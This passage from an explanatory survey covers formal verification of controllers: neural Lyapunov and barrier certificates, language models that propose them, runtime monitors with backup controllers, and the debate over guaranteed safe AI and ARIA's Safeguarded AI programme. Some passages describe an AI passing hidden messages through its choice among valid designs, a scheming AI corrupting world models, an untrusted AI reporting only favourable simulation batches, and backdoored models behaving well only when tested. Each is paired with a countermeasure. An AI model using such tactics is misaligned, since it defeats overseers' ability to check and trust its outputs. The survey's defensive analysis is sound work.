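in a disc of radius 100 around the rest point. Their run succeeded in the third round, after two counterexamples. With round numbers, such a run could go like this. The learner proposes V = x² + y². The verifier returns the state (3, 2), where V rises at a rate of 10. The learner gives y more weight and proposes x² + 10y², which falls at (3, 2) but rises at (20, 2). It then proposes x² + 2,500y², and the verifier finds no violation anywhere in the disc.

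The weight on y² has to be so large because the term xy pushes x outwards when y is above 1. The weight must grow roughly with the square of the radius. For the whole plane, no weight is large enough and no other polynomial works either, although the system always settles. Larger regions were harder for the real learner too. With two hidden units, Abate and colleagues' loop took 0.06 seconds for a radius of 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200. The loop is not guaranteed to finish, and it timed out at a radius of 500.

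Even if the conditions hold in the disc, a path that starts there can leave it. One that starts at (1, 10) reaches about x = 810 before it returns, far outside the region that the verifier checked. The certificate guarantees that a path stays in the disc only if the path starts where V is below some level and all states below that level lie in the disc. For V = x² + 2,500y², the largest such region is a thin ellipse that covers 2% of the disc. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this containment condition in the specification when the task is to prove that a given set of starting states leads to the rest point.

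On four systems with two or three variables, Abate and colleagues took between 0.29 and 33 seconds to find functions valid out to radii of 100 to 1,000. They considered only states in which no variable was negative. Two earlier methods that used the same kind of loop timed out beyond a radius of 1. Verification took all but 0.2 seconds of the 33-second run. It also took most of the computing time in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which trains neural certificates for hardware designs.

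These four systems had no controller to learn. In a system with a controller, the controller's output is part of the equations of motion, so the learner can adjust the controller and the certificate together until the conditions hold. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) extended their software for the loop to do this in *Fossil 2.0*, and also to handle systems that change in discrete time steps.

Žikelić and colleagues trained neural controllers to move a point between opposite corners of a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while noise disturbed its motion. The state has only two variables. A single controller trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and their method could not prove any guarantee for it. They then trained a separate controller for each move between rooms, with up to four hours for each, and searched for a route whose parts they could all verify. The three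 parts of the route they found had guaranteed success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%. That guarantee is too low to justify using a robot, although the true success rate is probably much higher, since the paths they plot for these controllers never touch a wall.

Two comparisons from the autumn of 2026 show the progress of neural methods since then. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) gave several tools five minutes for each of 109 systems from the control literature. The three neural tools found acceptable Lyapunov functions for 44, 50 and 63 of the systems. SOSTOOLS, an older program that searches for polynomials made up of sums of squares, found them for 68. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, five existing methods together succeeded on 19 of 51 systems, each of which at least one of the methods supports. Those successes were judged by the methods' own conditions,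 which sometimes leave out a small area around the rest point or accept a solver's answer that is correct only within a tolerance. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 without such allowances, 11 passed. In both comparisons, methods in which a language model proposed the function did best.

### Why each extra variable is expensive

An inequality has to hold at every state, so checking it becomes much harder with each added variable, as with the ACAS Xu grid. A verifier that divides the range of each variable into 100 pieces has 10,000 boxes to check for two variables and a trillion for six. Solvers that work with formulas don't need a grid, but extra variables make the formulas longer and increase the number of cases. Fu and colleagues note that solvers often time out on neural Lyapunov functions with only four to six variables.

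This limit has also shaped the tests researchers use. Cao and colleagues collected 233 examples from earlier work, of which 29 nominally had five or more variables. Seven were left after they removed duplicates and problems that effectively had fewer variables. High success rates on older collections are therefore little evidence that a method would work on a robot arm or a power grid.

One way out is to certify the parts separately. A system with six variables may consist of two halves with three each, and a grid for each half has a million boxes, so two million replace a trillion. The halves affect each other, however, so their certificates have to allow for that. Suppose that each half has a function that falls when the half is left alone, but that the other half can push up:

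dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + 0.5V₂, dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + 0.5V₁.

Adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least half its value, so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. If each half affects the other four times as strongly, with 2 in place of 0.5, the sum could grow, so adding the lines no longer proves that the whole system is stable, even though each half is stable by itself.

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), funded by the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, develops a general rule of this kind. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and the guarantees of the parts must imply the assumptions of whatever they feed into. Each connection may use up some of the decay, an amount called slack. Slacks add up as parts are joined, and the total must stay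 below the decay that the parts provide. The rule thus reduces the question of whether certified parts fit together to a check on the connections. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools to later work. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) applies related mathematics to layered controllers and uses a Lyapunov condition for the layer that tracks commands.

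Žikelić and colleagues instead divided their task by time, into successive moves. This keeps each proof small, but the guaranteed probabilities multiply, so ten moves guaranteed at 90% each give a guarantee of only about 35% for the whole trip.

### Language models that propose certificates

Control engineers often find a certificate by remembering one that worked for a similar system. Taheri, Taban and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models can do this in *BarrierBench* (2025). They assembled 100 systems with one to eight variables, 68 of which also needed a controller. Given a single prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a valid barrier function for 41 systems and OpenAI's GPT-4o for 17.

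They then built a loop around the model. It retrieves a similar solved problem as an example, prompts the model for a barrier function and, if needed, a controller, and tests the answer on 5,000 sampled states. Only candidates that pass go to a solver, and any counterexamples go back to the model. For the first two corrections the model adjusts the coefficients, and after that it may change the form of the function. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems this way, 49 of them on the first attempt, and GPT-4o solved 46. Claude's ten failures involved complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. In some, the model found no valid function, and in others the solver could not determine whether the function was valid.

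The figure of 90 needs a qualification, because the loop could use polynomial approximations in place of functions that some solvers cannot handle, such as the cosine. The proof is then about a slightly different system, unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by sending whatever the solvers can't settle to the proof assistant Lean. One of their systems has two variables and two control inputs, each limited to the range from −1 to 1. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the barrier, with the control inputs

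u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

Solvers quickly proved that the inputs stay within their limits, that the starting states lie inside the circle and that the unsafe states lie outside it. The remaining condition, that the system moves inwards everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the one solver that could handle it ran out of time. The model then wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt. On the circle, the control inputs shrink x₁² + x₂² at a rate of at least 1. The interaction between the variables can reduce that rate by at most 0.7, and the cosine term can't reduce it, because a cosine is never below −1. The net rate is therefore at least 0.3.

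The system solved 81 of 105 such problems, including 8 of the 10 that Taheri and colleagues had failed to solve. With a single proposal and no feedback, it solved 63. Because the conditions are exact, this is a stronger result than the 90 out of 100, although the two sets of problems differ. The result still depends partly on trusting the solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 successes. Lean checked the other 43. The model could write only the proofs, and the program kept the theorem statements fixed and rejected any additional axioms.

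One experiment by Cao and colleagues is relevant to De Moura's argument that a bare pass or fail gives a model nothing to learn from. They had the model retry 26 conditions for which the first Lean proof had failed. It repaired 1 proof when the only feedback was that the proof had failed, 17 when it received Lean's error messages, and 21 when the program had sorted those messages and added relevant lemmas.

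High-dimensional problems remain harder. The system solved 8 of the 14 new problems that Cao and colleagues constructed with many interacting variables, compared with 66 of the 80 problems from the literature.

Finding Lyapunov functions may not require a large model. Fu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model, to propose which terms the function should contain, such as x₁² or x₂²·eˣ¹. A standard optimisation then finds the coefficients. If every proposal fails, a search program adds, removes or swaps terms. Before fine-tuning, the model found acceptable functions for 47 of the 109 published systems when it wrote them out in full, and for 78 when it only proposed the terms. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, and on solutions that the search program had found for systems the model missed, raised the number to 92. The training took 7.4 hours on one consumer graphics card.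 Some of the 92 passed numerical tests without a complete proof, so the result is not directly comparable with Cao and colleagues' 81.

Another approach is to train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, solely to write Lyapunov functions. Training examples are easy to make by choosing V first and then generating a system that makes it fall. Fu and colleagues tested a transformer that Alfarano and colleagues had trained this way, and it succeeded on 41 of the 109 published systems. It succeeded on 59 when Fu and colleagues kept its terms but recomputed the coefficients. The Qwen model, with no training for this task, did better than that when it also supplied only the terms, which suggests that general knowledge of mathematics helps here.

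### Monitors and backup controllers

These methods all involve proving something about the main controller. It is often easier to leave that controller unverified and limit what it can do, as the pump's capping rule did. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "shield" for a component that intercepts unsafe actions and replaces them with safe ones. Žikelić and colleagues list shielding among the ways to keep a system safe while it learns by trial and error.

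In a related arrangement, the Simplex architecture, a main controller runs the system while a runtime monitor checks whether the system and its surroundings stay within the conditions covered by the proof. If the monitor can no longer confirm this, it hands control to a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees. The monitor has to check that the backup could still take over successfully after the main controller's next action, not just that the current state is safe. For example, a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but no backup could prevent the crash.

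Consider a warehouse robot that has to drive 20 m and stop at a wall. Its top speed is 4 m/s, and a neural network decides when to accelerate and brake. The backup controller simply brakes. The world model assumes that the brakes always slow the robot by at least 1 m/s², even on a damp floor. At speed v the robot then needs at most v²/2 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, the function

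B = v²/2 − d

is at most 0 exactly when the backup can stop in time. While the robot brakes at a rate b, B changes at the rate (1 − b)v, which is never positive if b is at least 1. So once the backup takes over, B cannot rise, and the robot stops before the wall or at it.

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second. At top speed the robot needs 8 m to stop and covers 0.4 m between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller while at least 8.4 m remain. The robot then cannot hit the wall, whatever the network does.

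The shield makes the robot slower. On a dry floor, the robot can brake at 2 m/s². If it also accelerates at 2 m/s², it could cover the distance in 7 seconds, with two seconds of acceleration, three at top speed and two of braking. A shield that intervenes as little as possible but must allow for a damp floor makes it brake gently over the last 8 m. The trip then takes 8 seconds, or 14% longer, even if the checks are instantaneous. A sensor that reliably recognised a dry floor could save that second, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

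On ice the brakes may slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s². If the robot starts to brake 8 m from the wall at top speed, it hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. A monitor could detect that the robot is slowing too little, but by then the backup controller is already braking as hard as it can.

Other violations are even harder to notice in time. In the example with noise, a monitor could compute each disturbance from successive readings of x and estimate the variance. A few hundred readings would be enough to detect a variance of 0.04 caused by ordinary noise. But if the disturbance is 0 except for a jump of 5 once every 2,500 steps on average, the monitor will probably detect no noise until the jump that makes the machine unsafe.

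The arrangement also needs a state that the backup can safely reach. Stopping works for a robot, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and stopping a pump leaves the patient in pain. For aircraft, a monitor could check advisories against the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved for ACAS X, but something else would have to supply a safe advisory whenever the monitor blocked one.

Monitoring may also reduce the computation that extra variables require. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes checking a neural certificate while the system is running. Checking only the states the system could reach in the next few moments takes much less computation than checking every state in advance. But it may reveal a faulty certificate only when the system is already moving, so there must be a backup that can take over from whatever state the system is in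 then.

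## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and the dispute over modelling the world

The certificates for robots and noisy machines started from equations that someone had already written down. For a busy road or a living cell, people first have to produce those equations, and critics of formal guarantees doubt that they can do it well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. The terms world model, specification and verifier come from their 2024 paper, in which they call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate, whose group trained neural networks to be Lyapunov functions. A British government programme, Safeguarded AI, has since funded work on the idea.

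### The case against relying on tests

Developers of general-purpose models look for dangerous behaviour with standard tests and with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke it. Dalrymple and colleagues object that these methods can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though evaluators had studied it for several months. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that others have practically no hope of finding. A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

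Their example of a simple empirical guarantee is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. To be 95% confident, the testers would need about three million miles without a failure. The conclusion also depends on traffic conditions staying the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the test results would then no longer reflect the traffic the car faces.

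Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for calculating before building but a weaker one for proofs, because structural engineers use approximate models and, as Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, treat the results as estimates.

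### Eleven grades of verifier

The formal definition has four parts. The policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of staying safe. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution. Most of the dispute concerns this last requirement.

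Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people wrote | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
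| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outputs alone |
| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
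| 6 | – | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed at likely failures first |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

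They count only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong. They allow a single system to mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. They place handwritten world models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody derived the pump's exact sensor from the laws of physics, so level 3 fits better.

A high grade for one component also means little without the others. Reluplex proved properties of single ACAS Xu advisories. These proofs arguably reach level 9 for the verifier and, because the properties hold whatever the other aircraft does, level 5 for the world model. However, the properties do not rule out a collision.

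### A self-driving car and unknowns without a probability

Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For a self-driving car, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules, some of which take priority over others. A rule against hitting people might outrank one about staying in lane. The car must also satisfy a smaller set of core rules in situations its designers did not plan for. The world model describes the car, other road users, the weather, the time of day and what the people involved want. Experts write some parts of it and a learning system supplies others.

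The outline doesn't specify a verifier, but an example can show what one would have to do. Two cars drive at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and each can brake at up to 8 m/s². When the front car brakes, the self-driving car behind it usually brakes fully after half a second, but one time in 1,000 its camera misses the brake lights at first and it takes a full second. At full braking, both cars need 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop, so the gap shrinks by at most the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. That distance is 10 m after a normal reaction and 20 m after a slow one, so only a slow reaction can lead to a collision.

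The camera's lapses have a known probability, but the front driver's behaviour does not. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty. In the world model, the driver may brake at any moment and at any strength up to 8 m/s², with no probabilities assigned to these possibilities. This produces a set of probability distributions, one for each way the driver might behave. If the driver never brakes, the probability of a collision is 0, and if the driver brakes as hard as possible, it is 1 in 1,000. The verifier has to report the worst case, 1 in 1,000.

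An engineer who had seen hard braking on one trip in 10,000 could multiply that rate by the worst-case figure of 1 in 1,000 and claim a risk of 1 in 10 million per trip. That claim would be wrong if people started braking sharply in front of autonomous cars for fun, but the worst-case figure would stay the same. If the specification requires a risk below 1 in a million, the car has to keep a gap of more than 20 m, at which no collision is possible in the model.

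The model itself may be wrong, for example because the rear car's brakes have worn out. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the car takes ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96% for an hour of driving and 42% for a day. Using the formula requires a value for ε, which no proof about the model can provide.

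### A proof about a model

Dickson's main objection, based on how engineers use formal verification today, is that they will get guarantees at most about rough approximations of the world, and only for short periods. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the tool PropCheck to show that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail on Mars because of its own bugs, but nobody proved anything about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk. Autonomous cars, despite enormous investment, still come with no proof that they won't crash.

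The same argument also comes from people who fear advanced AI far more than Dickson does. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" to its title question. It argues that a proof about an AI may not hold for the AI's actual behaviour if we are wrong about how the world works.

Even a correct proof about a program assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there, which depends on the physics of the chip. Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads certain parts of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows. Omohundro proposes extending the world model to cover the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model just moves the problem, since someone then has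 to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users, would rather safety researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can criticize them. This is an advantage over an informal safety argument, but less of one over testing the real device, which can expose a false assumption that nobody wrote down. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI's own model might be a neural network that people can't interpret, and the AI might succeed by trying repeatedly and correcting its mistakes.

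The dispute is partly about how strong a guarantee the proposal offers. Dickson writes that its advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper allows the specification to include probabilities of harm, and the paper's formal definition confirms this. Dickson's description better fits an earlier paper that Dickson also attacks, *Provably safe systems* (2023), in which Tegmark and Omohundro argue that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

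Dickson also understates what people have already proved about physical systems. Jeannin and colleagues proved a theorem about the motion of two aircraft, not just the code that issues advisories. Their theorem is also about a model, but engineers can compare the model's assumptions about pilots with flight data.

### Measuring the starting point

Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that in 2024 finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand. Dickson argues that if a proof about people needs a model of their brains, the measurements will not exist any time soon.

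*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a safety proof needs a sound over-approximation, and rarely needs exact predictions. Such a model may allow things that never happen, but it must not exclude anything that can. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true, and sufficient for the proof, even if nobody knows the exact temperature.

How well this works depends on whether errors shrink or grow. If w always lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the earlier machine with x′ = 0.5x + w, each step halves the old uncertainty and adds at most 0.1. Even if we know only that the starting deviation lies between −4 and 4, x is certainly within 0.21 of the target after ten steps. Measuring the start more accurately would hardly improve this bound.

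Now suppose x′ = 2x. If we know the start to within 0.001, we know x to within about 1 after ten steps and to within about 1,000 after twenty. To predict ten steps further, we have to measure the start about a thousand times as accurately. Weather behaves somewhat like this, and Dickson is right that bounds don't help much there.

A controller can sometimes make a quantity shrink when it would otherwise grow. Suppose x doubles at every step. If the controller measures x each time and subtracts 1.5 times the reading, 2x becomes 0.5x, and a sensor error of at most 0.01 adds at most 0.015 per step. Even a rough sensor can then guarantee that x stays within fixed bounds permanently. But the controller has to act often and strongly enough, which is realistic for a balancing robot but not for an epidemic. Ammann accepts a restriction of this kind and recommends the approach for fields where the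 science is solid and chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains.

### What caution costs

A bound can be sound but too loose to be useful. Omohundro's example is the function x − x for x between 0 and 1, which is always 0. A program that bounds each x separately, like the first attempt at the network with two hidden units, gives bounds of −1 and 1.

Caution can reduce performance even when the bounds are exact. Allowing for a damp floor lengthened the warehouse robot's trip from 7 seconds to 8. If the shield must also allow for ice, where the robot may brake at only 0.5 m/s², the robot must start to slow down 16 m before the wall, and the trip takes 10 seconds. In a warehouse that never freezes, allowing for ice would add 2 seconds to the trip every time without making the robot safer.

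In the comments on a 2024 post by Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, a critic argued that bounds on a large language model would become too wide to be informative. Omohundro conceded that bounding such networks may not be fruitful. He proposed instead that the AI should write a program or a simple controller for the task and prove that it meets the safety requirements. Without such a proof, the AI should take no action in a dangerous setting. The critic called this "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it had to cover every potentially dangerous use of AI. Hatfield-Dodds likewise doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best. This objection is weak for a pump or a brake, which a short program can already control, but much stronger for a system that has to hold a conversation.

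Monitoring is the other common reply. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was the hardest part to model, and the team approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how large the error of this approximation can be, but a monitor could compare the ball's actual motion with the prediction and switch to a backup controller when they differ. One commenter on Ammann's post approved of monitoring but said a real guarantee would make it pointless. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model matches reality closely enough, and the monitor checks whether it does. The comment is still a fair warning about the word "guaranteed", especially where a departure from the model causes damage before anyone can react.

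Monitoring also weakens Dickson's complaint about short periods. In the version of the Simplex architecture that Ammann describes, the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. A series of short proofs can therefore protect a long run, if the backup controller can reach a safe state.

### People in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a readable and accurate model of a human being. They suggest requiring the specification to hold for everything a person might do, as with the driver of the car ahead. This requirement is practical for the driver because physics limits what a car can do in the next second.

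A chatbot has no such protection, because a reader might do something terrible after reading any answer, so a proof that covers every possible reaction would have to forbid every answer. Dickson adds that the developer cannot know which minds to model, because the reader may post the text online or put it in a speech. It is also unclear what the specification should prohibit, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The post does not attempt one, and it describes chatbots as a poor fit for the approach.

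Systems that depend on crowds fall between the driver and the chatbot. Ammann suggests that individual behaviour may average out in these systems. If a million households each have a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of one another, a grid operator can expect 100,000 kettles and be almost certain that the actual number will be within 1,500 of that. But if half of the households are watching the same football match, they may all boil water at half-time. Their choices are then no longer independent, so a careful model also has to set an upper limit for such peaks.

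Ammann also considers an AI that uses its output to influence the people who read it, for example by hiding a message in irrelevant details of an engineering design. If 1,024 designs satisfy the specification, the AI can encode 10 bits by choosing among them. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Such a proof may be feasible for a narrow task with a small solution, but many different programs can do the same thing, so an engineer would first have to define a standard form.

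### From a whole body to a patch of membrane

DNA synthesis machines build genetic material to order, and a customer might order a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. According to Dickson, predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the entire body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one especially simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting such a requirement would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

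Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the world model needs to describe only the machine and how customers might join short pieces together, without simulating a body. However, the list will not include new viruses.

Ammann proposes a test that could also catch new viruses. A program would model how each protein encoded by a genetic sequence interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair can let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

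This shows how a conservative question can be far smaller than an exact one, but it does not meet the original specification. A sequence that codes for a poison might pass, and so might one inserted into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a route Dickson mentions. The verifier would also need proved error bounds for how proteins interact, including the rare variants that some people carry. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

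Dickson raises a further problem that would remain even then. The proof describes a design, but the machine the buyer receives may have a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication together with hardware that reveals tampering. Authentication can show that the machine runs the software named in the proof, but inspectors would have to check whether its valves match the drawings.

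### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists 14 projects that would advance the approach. One is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Omohundro explains that in ordinary locks, the same part senses the key's shape and checks whether the key is correct, which lockpickers exploit. A better design would separate these functions so that nothing a pick can reach reveals anything about the correct key.

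The lock is a good test because it is a very narrow physical system that still faces a clever opponent. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper, called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would.

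Goldhaber needs a formally verified design and at least three working copies of the lock by the end of 2026. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If experts then try to pick the lock and fail by the end of 2027, Goldhaber wins. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both parties give half their stakes to charity. Readers immediately asked what counts as picking, and whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would qualify. The parties left such questions to an arbiter, but a proof would need an exact definition of picking.

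Goldhaber did not concede, but later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. At these stakes, the bet breaks even at about a 9% chance of success. The first deadline is less than a month away, and the bet looks likely to be decided by a lack of attempts. That would support Hatfield-Dodds's prediction, but it would be little evidence about whether a determined team could build the lock.

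### When a language model writes the world model

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help much with modelling. Dickson argues that human experts have spent millions of hours on physics and biology, and that an AI at their level would only add more experts. This argument is persuasive for a simulation of the human body, but much less so for a pump or a warehouse, where experts already know how to write the model and the obstacle is the cost of their time.

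For surroundings too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make random choices. One for the robot might make the floor damp on 10% of days, choose a braking rate to match, and calculate where the robot stops. People can read and correct such a program, unlike a neural network trained as a simulator. Depending on how thoroughly people audit it, the program would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making the programs predict accurately.

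Ammann cites WorldCoder, a 2024 system in which a language model builds a world model by writing code and interacting with its environment, as evidence that AI is becoming able to do this work. But Ammann does not want to automate it fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put errors into the model. A narrower assistant would suggest additions and search for surprising consequences. For example, it might show a warehouse engineer that the model allows a robot to stop instantly when its battery dies.

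Nothing checks a world model the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a language model reads the records of 10,000 stops on dry and damp floors and writes a program in which the brakes always slow the robot by at least 1 m/s². The program agrees with every record, and the proof that the robot never hits the wall is valid. But 10,000 stops without an exception show only, with 95% confidence, that exceptions occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 stops, and only if future stops resemble past ones. A robot that stops 1,000 times a day could still have an exception every three or four days. The proof uses evidence about brakes to reach a conclusion about crashes, but it can't add to that evidence, so the guarantee here has the same weakness as the million test miles.

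A language model can improve on the records by drawing on its training text. From text about warehouse doors standing open in winter and brakes working badly on ice, it may add a case that no sensor recorded. But it may also add a plausible braking rate for ice that nobody has measured. An engineer can check that rate by freezing a wet floor and braking the robot on it, because the robot's environment is small enough to test physically.

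## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In February 2024, three months before the framework paper appeared, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published a plan to apply the same ideas to real systems such as power grids. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding, and its first director was David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. ARIA has since cancelled two large parts of the plan and now puts cybersecurity first.

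### From a world model to a gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to build a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI agent operate only within verified limits. General-purpose models would do much of the work. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide when a large battery charges and discharges. The workflow would go roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose model collects data from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers and drafts a world model of the grid, including how demand varies and how often power stations fail. Engineers correct and audit the draft.
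2. The engineers and the model write a specification. It states what counts as harm, how likely harm may be, and how well the battery has to do its job.
3. A training program adapts a powerful general-purpose model into a network that runs the battery and is easy to verify, for example by pruning it. During training, a verifier can block unsafe actions, and any counterexamples it finds become new training data.
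4. Another version of the general-purpose model searches for a certificate that the network keeps the probability of harm below the limit for a set period. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate.
5. The operator puts the network in charge of the battery. A monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller takes over when the verifier cannot show that the network's next actions are safe.

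People have to trust the world model, but not the network or the model that found the proof. Dalrymple therefore wanted a modelling language that people can read and use to combine models from different fields. For instance, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so a model of the grid may need to draw on a model of the disease.

Because AI might not be able to find full proofs for systems of this size, the plan also allowed for weaker evidence from random simulations. An untrusted AI could cheat by reporting only its most favorable results. Suppose the battery's controller causes a blackout on an average of one in 1,000 simulated days. If the AI runs five batches of 1,000 days, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one batch without a blackout, which it could then report alone. To prevent this, the random numbers can come from a public source that the AI cannot influence,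 and a checker can confirm that the AI used them, though the result is still a statistical estimate.

### Harm that the AI itself causes

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Consider a patient at home who depends on an electric ventilator, and an AI that chooses which districts lose power when supply runs short. Let H₁ mean that the patient comes to harm with the AI in charge, and H₀ that the patient would have come to harm with the AI inactive. One way to write the specification is

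P(H₁ and not H₀) ≤ p.

To calculate this probability, the world model has to simulate each night twice, once with the AI and once without it, keeping the weather, demand and breakdowns the same. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely nights. Without the AI, the patient comes to harm on 20 of them, and with the AI on only 5. The patient would have come to harm anyway on 3 of those 5 nights, but on the other 2 the AI moved a power cut into the patient's district. Only these 2 count, so the probability is 2 in 10,000. If p is 1 in 10,000, the AI fails, even though it prevents harm on 17 nights.

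Whether it should fail is a moral question. A vaccine that saves many people and injures a few others could fail a strict version of the same test.

An operator can't check this specification by counting accidents. The counts would show rates of 20 and 5 in 10,000, but the AI might have caused all of the 5 accidents or none of them. Nobody can observe the same night both with and without the AI, so working out what the AI caused requires a world model. When a probability is unknown, such as that of a saboteur's actions, the verifier again has to assume the worst case.

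What the specification permits also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an autopilot does nothing in mid-flight, the plane may crash. H₀ would then be true on every flight, and the specification would permit any number of crashes. It makes more sense to compare the autopilot with the human pilot who would otherwise be flying, but then the world model has to include the pilot. Like the pump that never delivers a dose, an AI that always stays idle meets the specification, so the workflow also needs a performance requirement.

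### Three claims to refute

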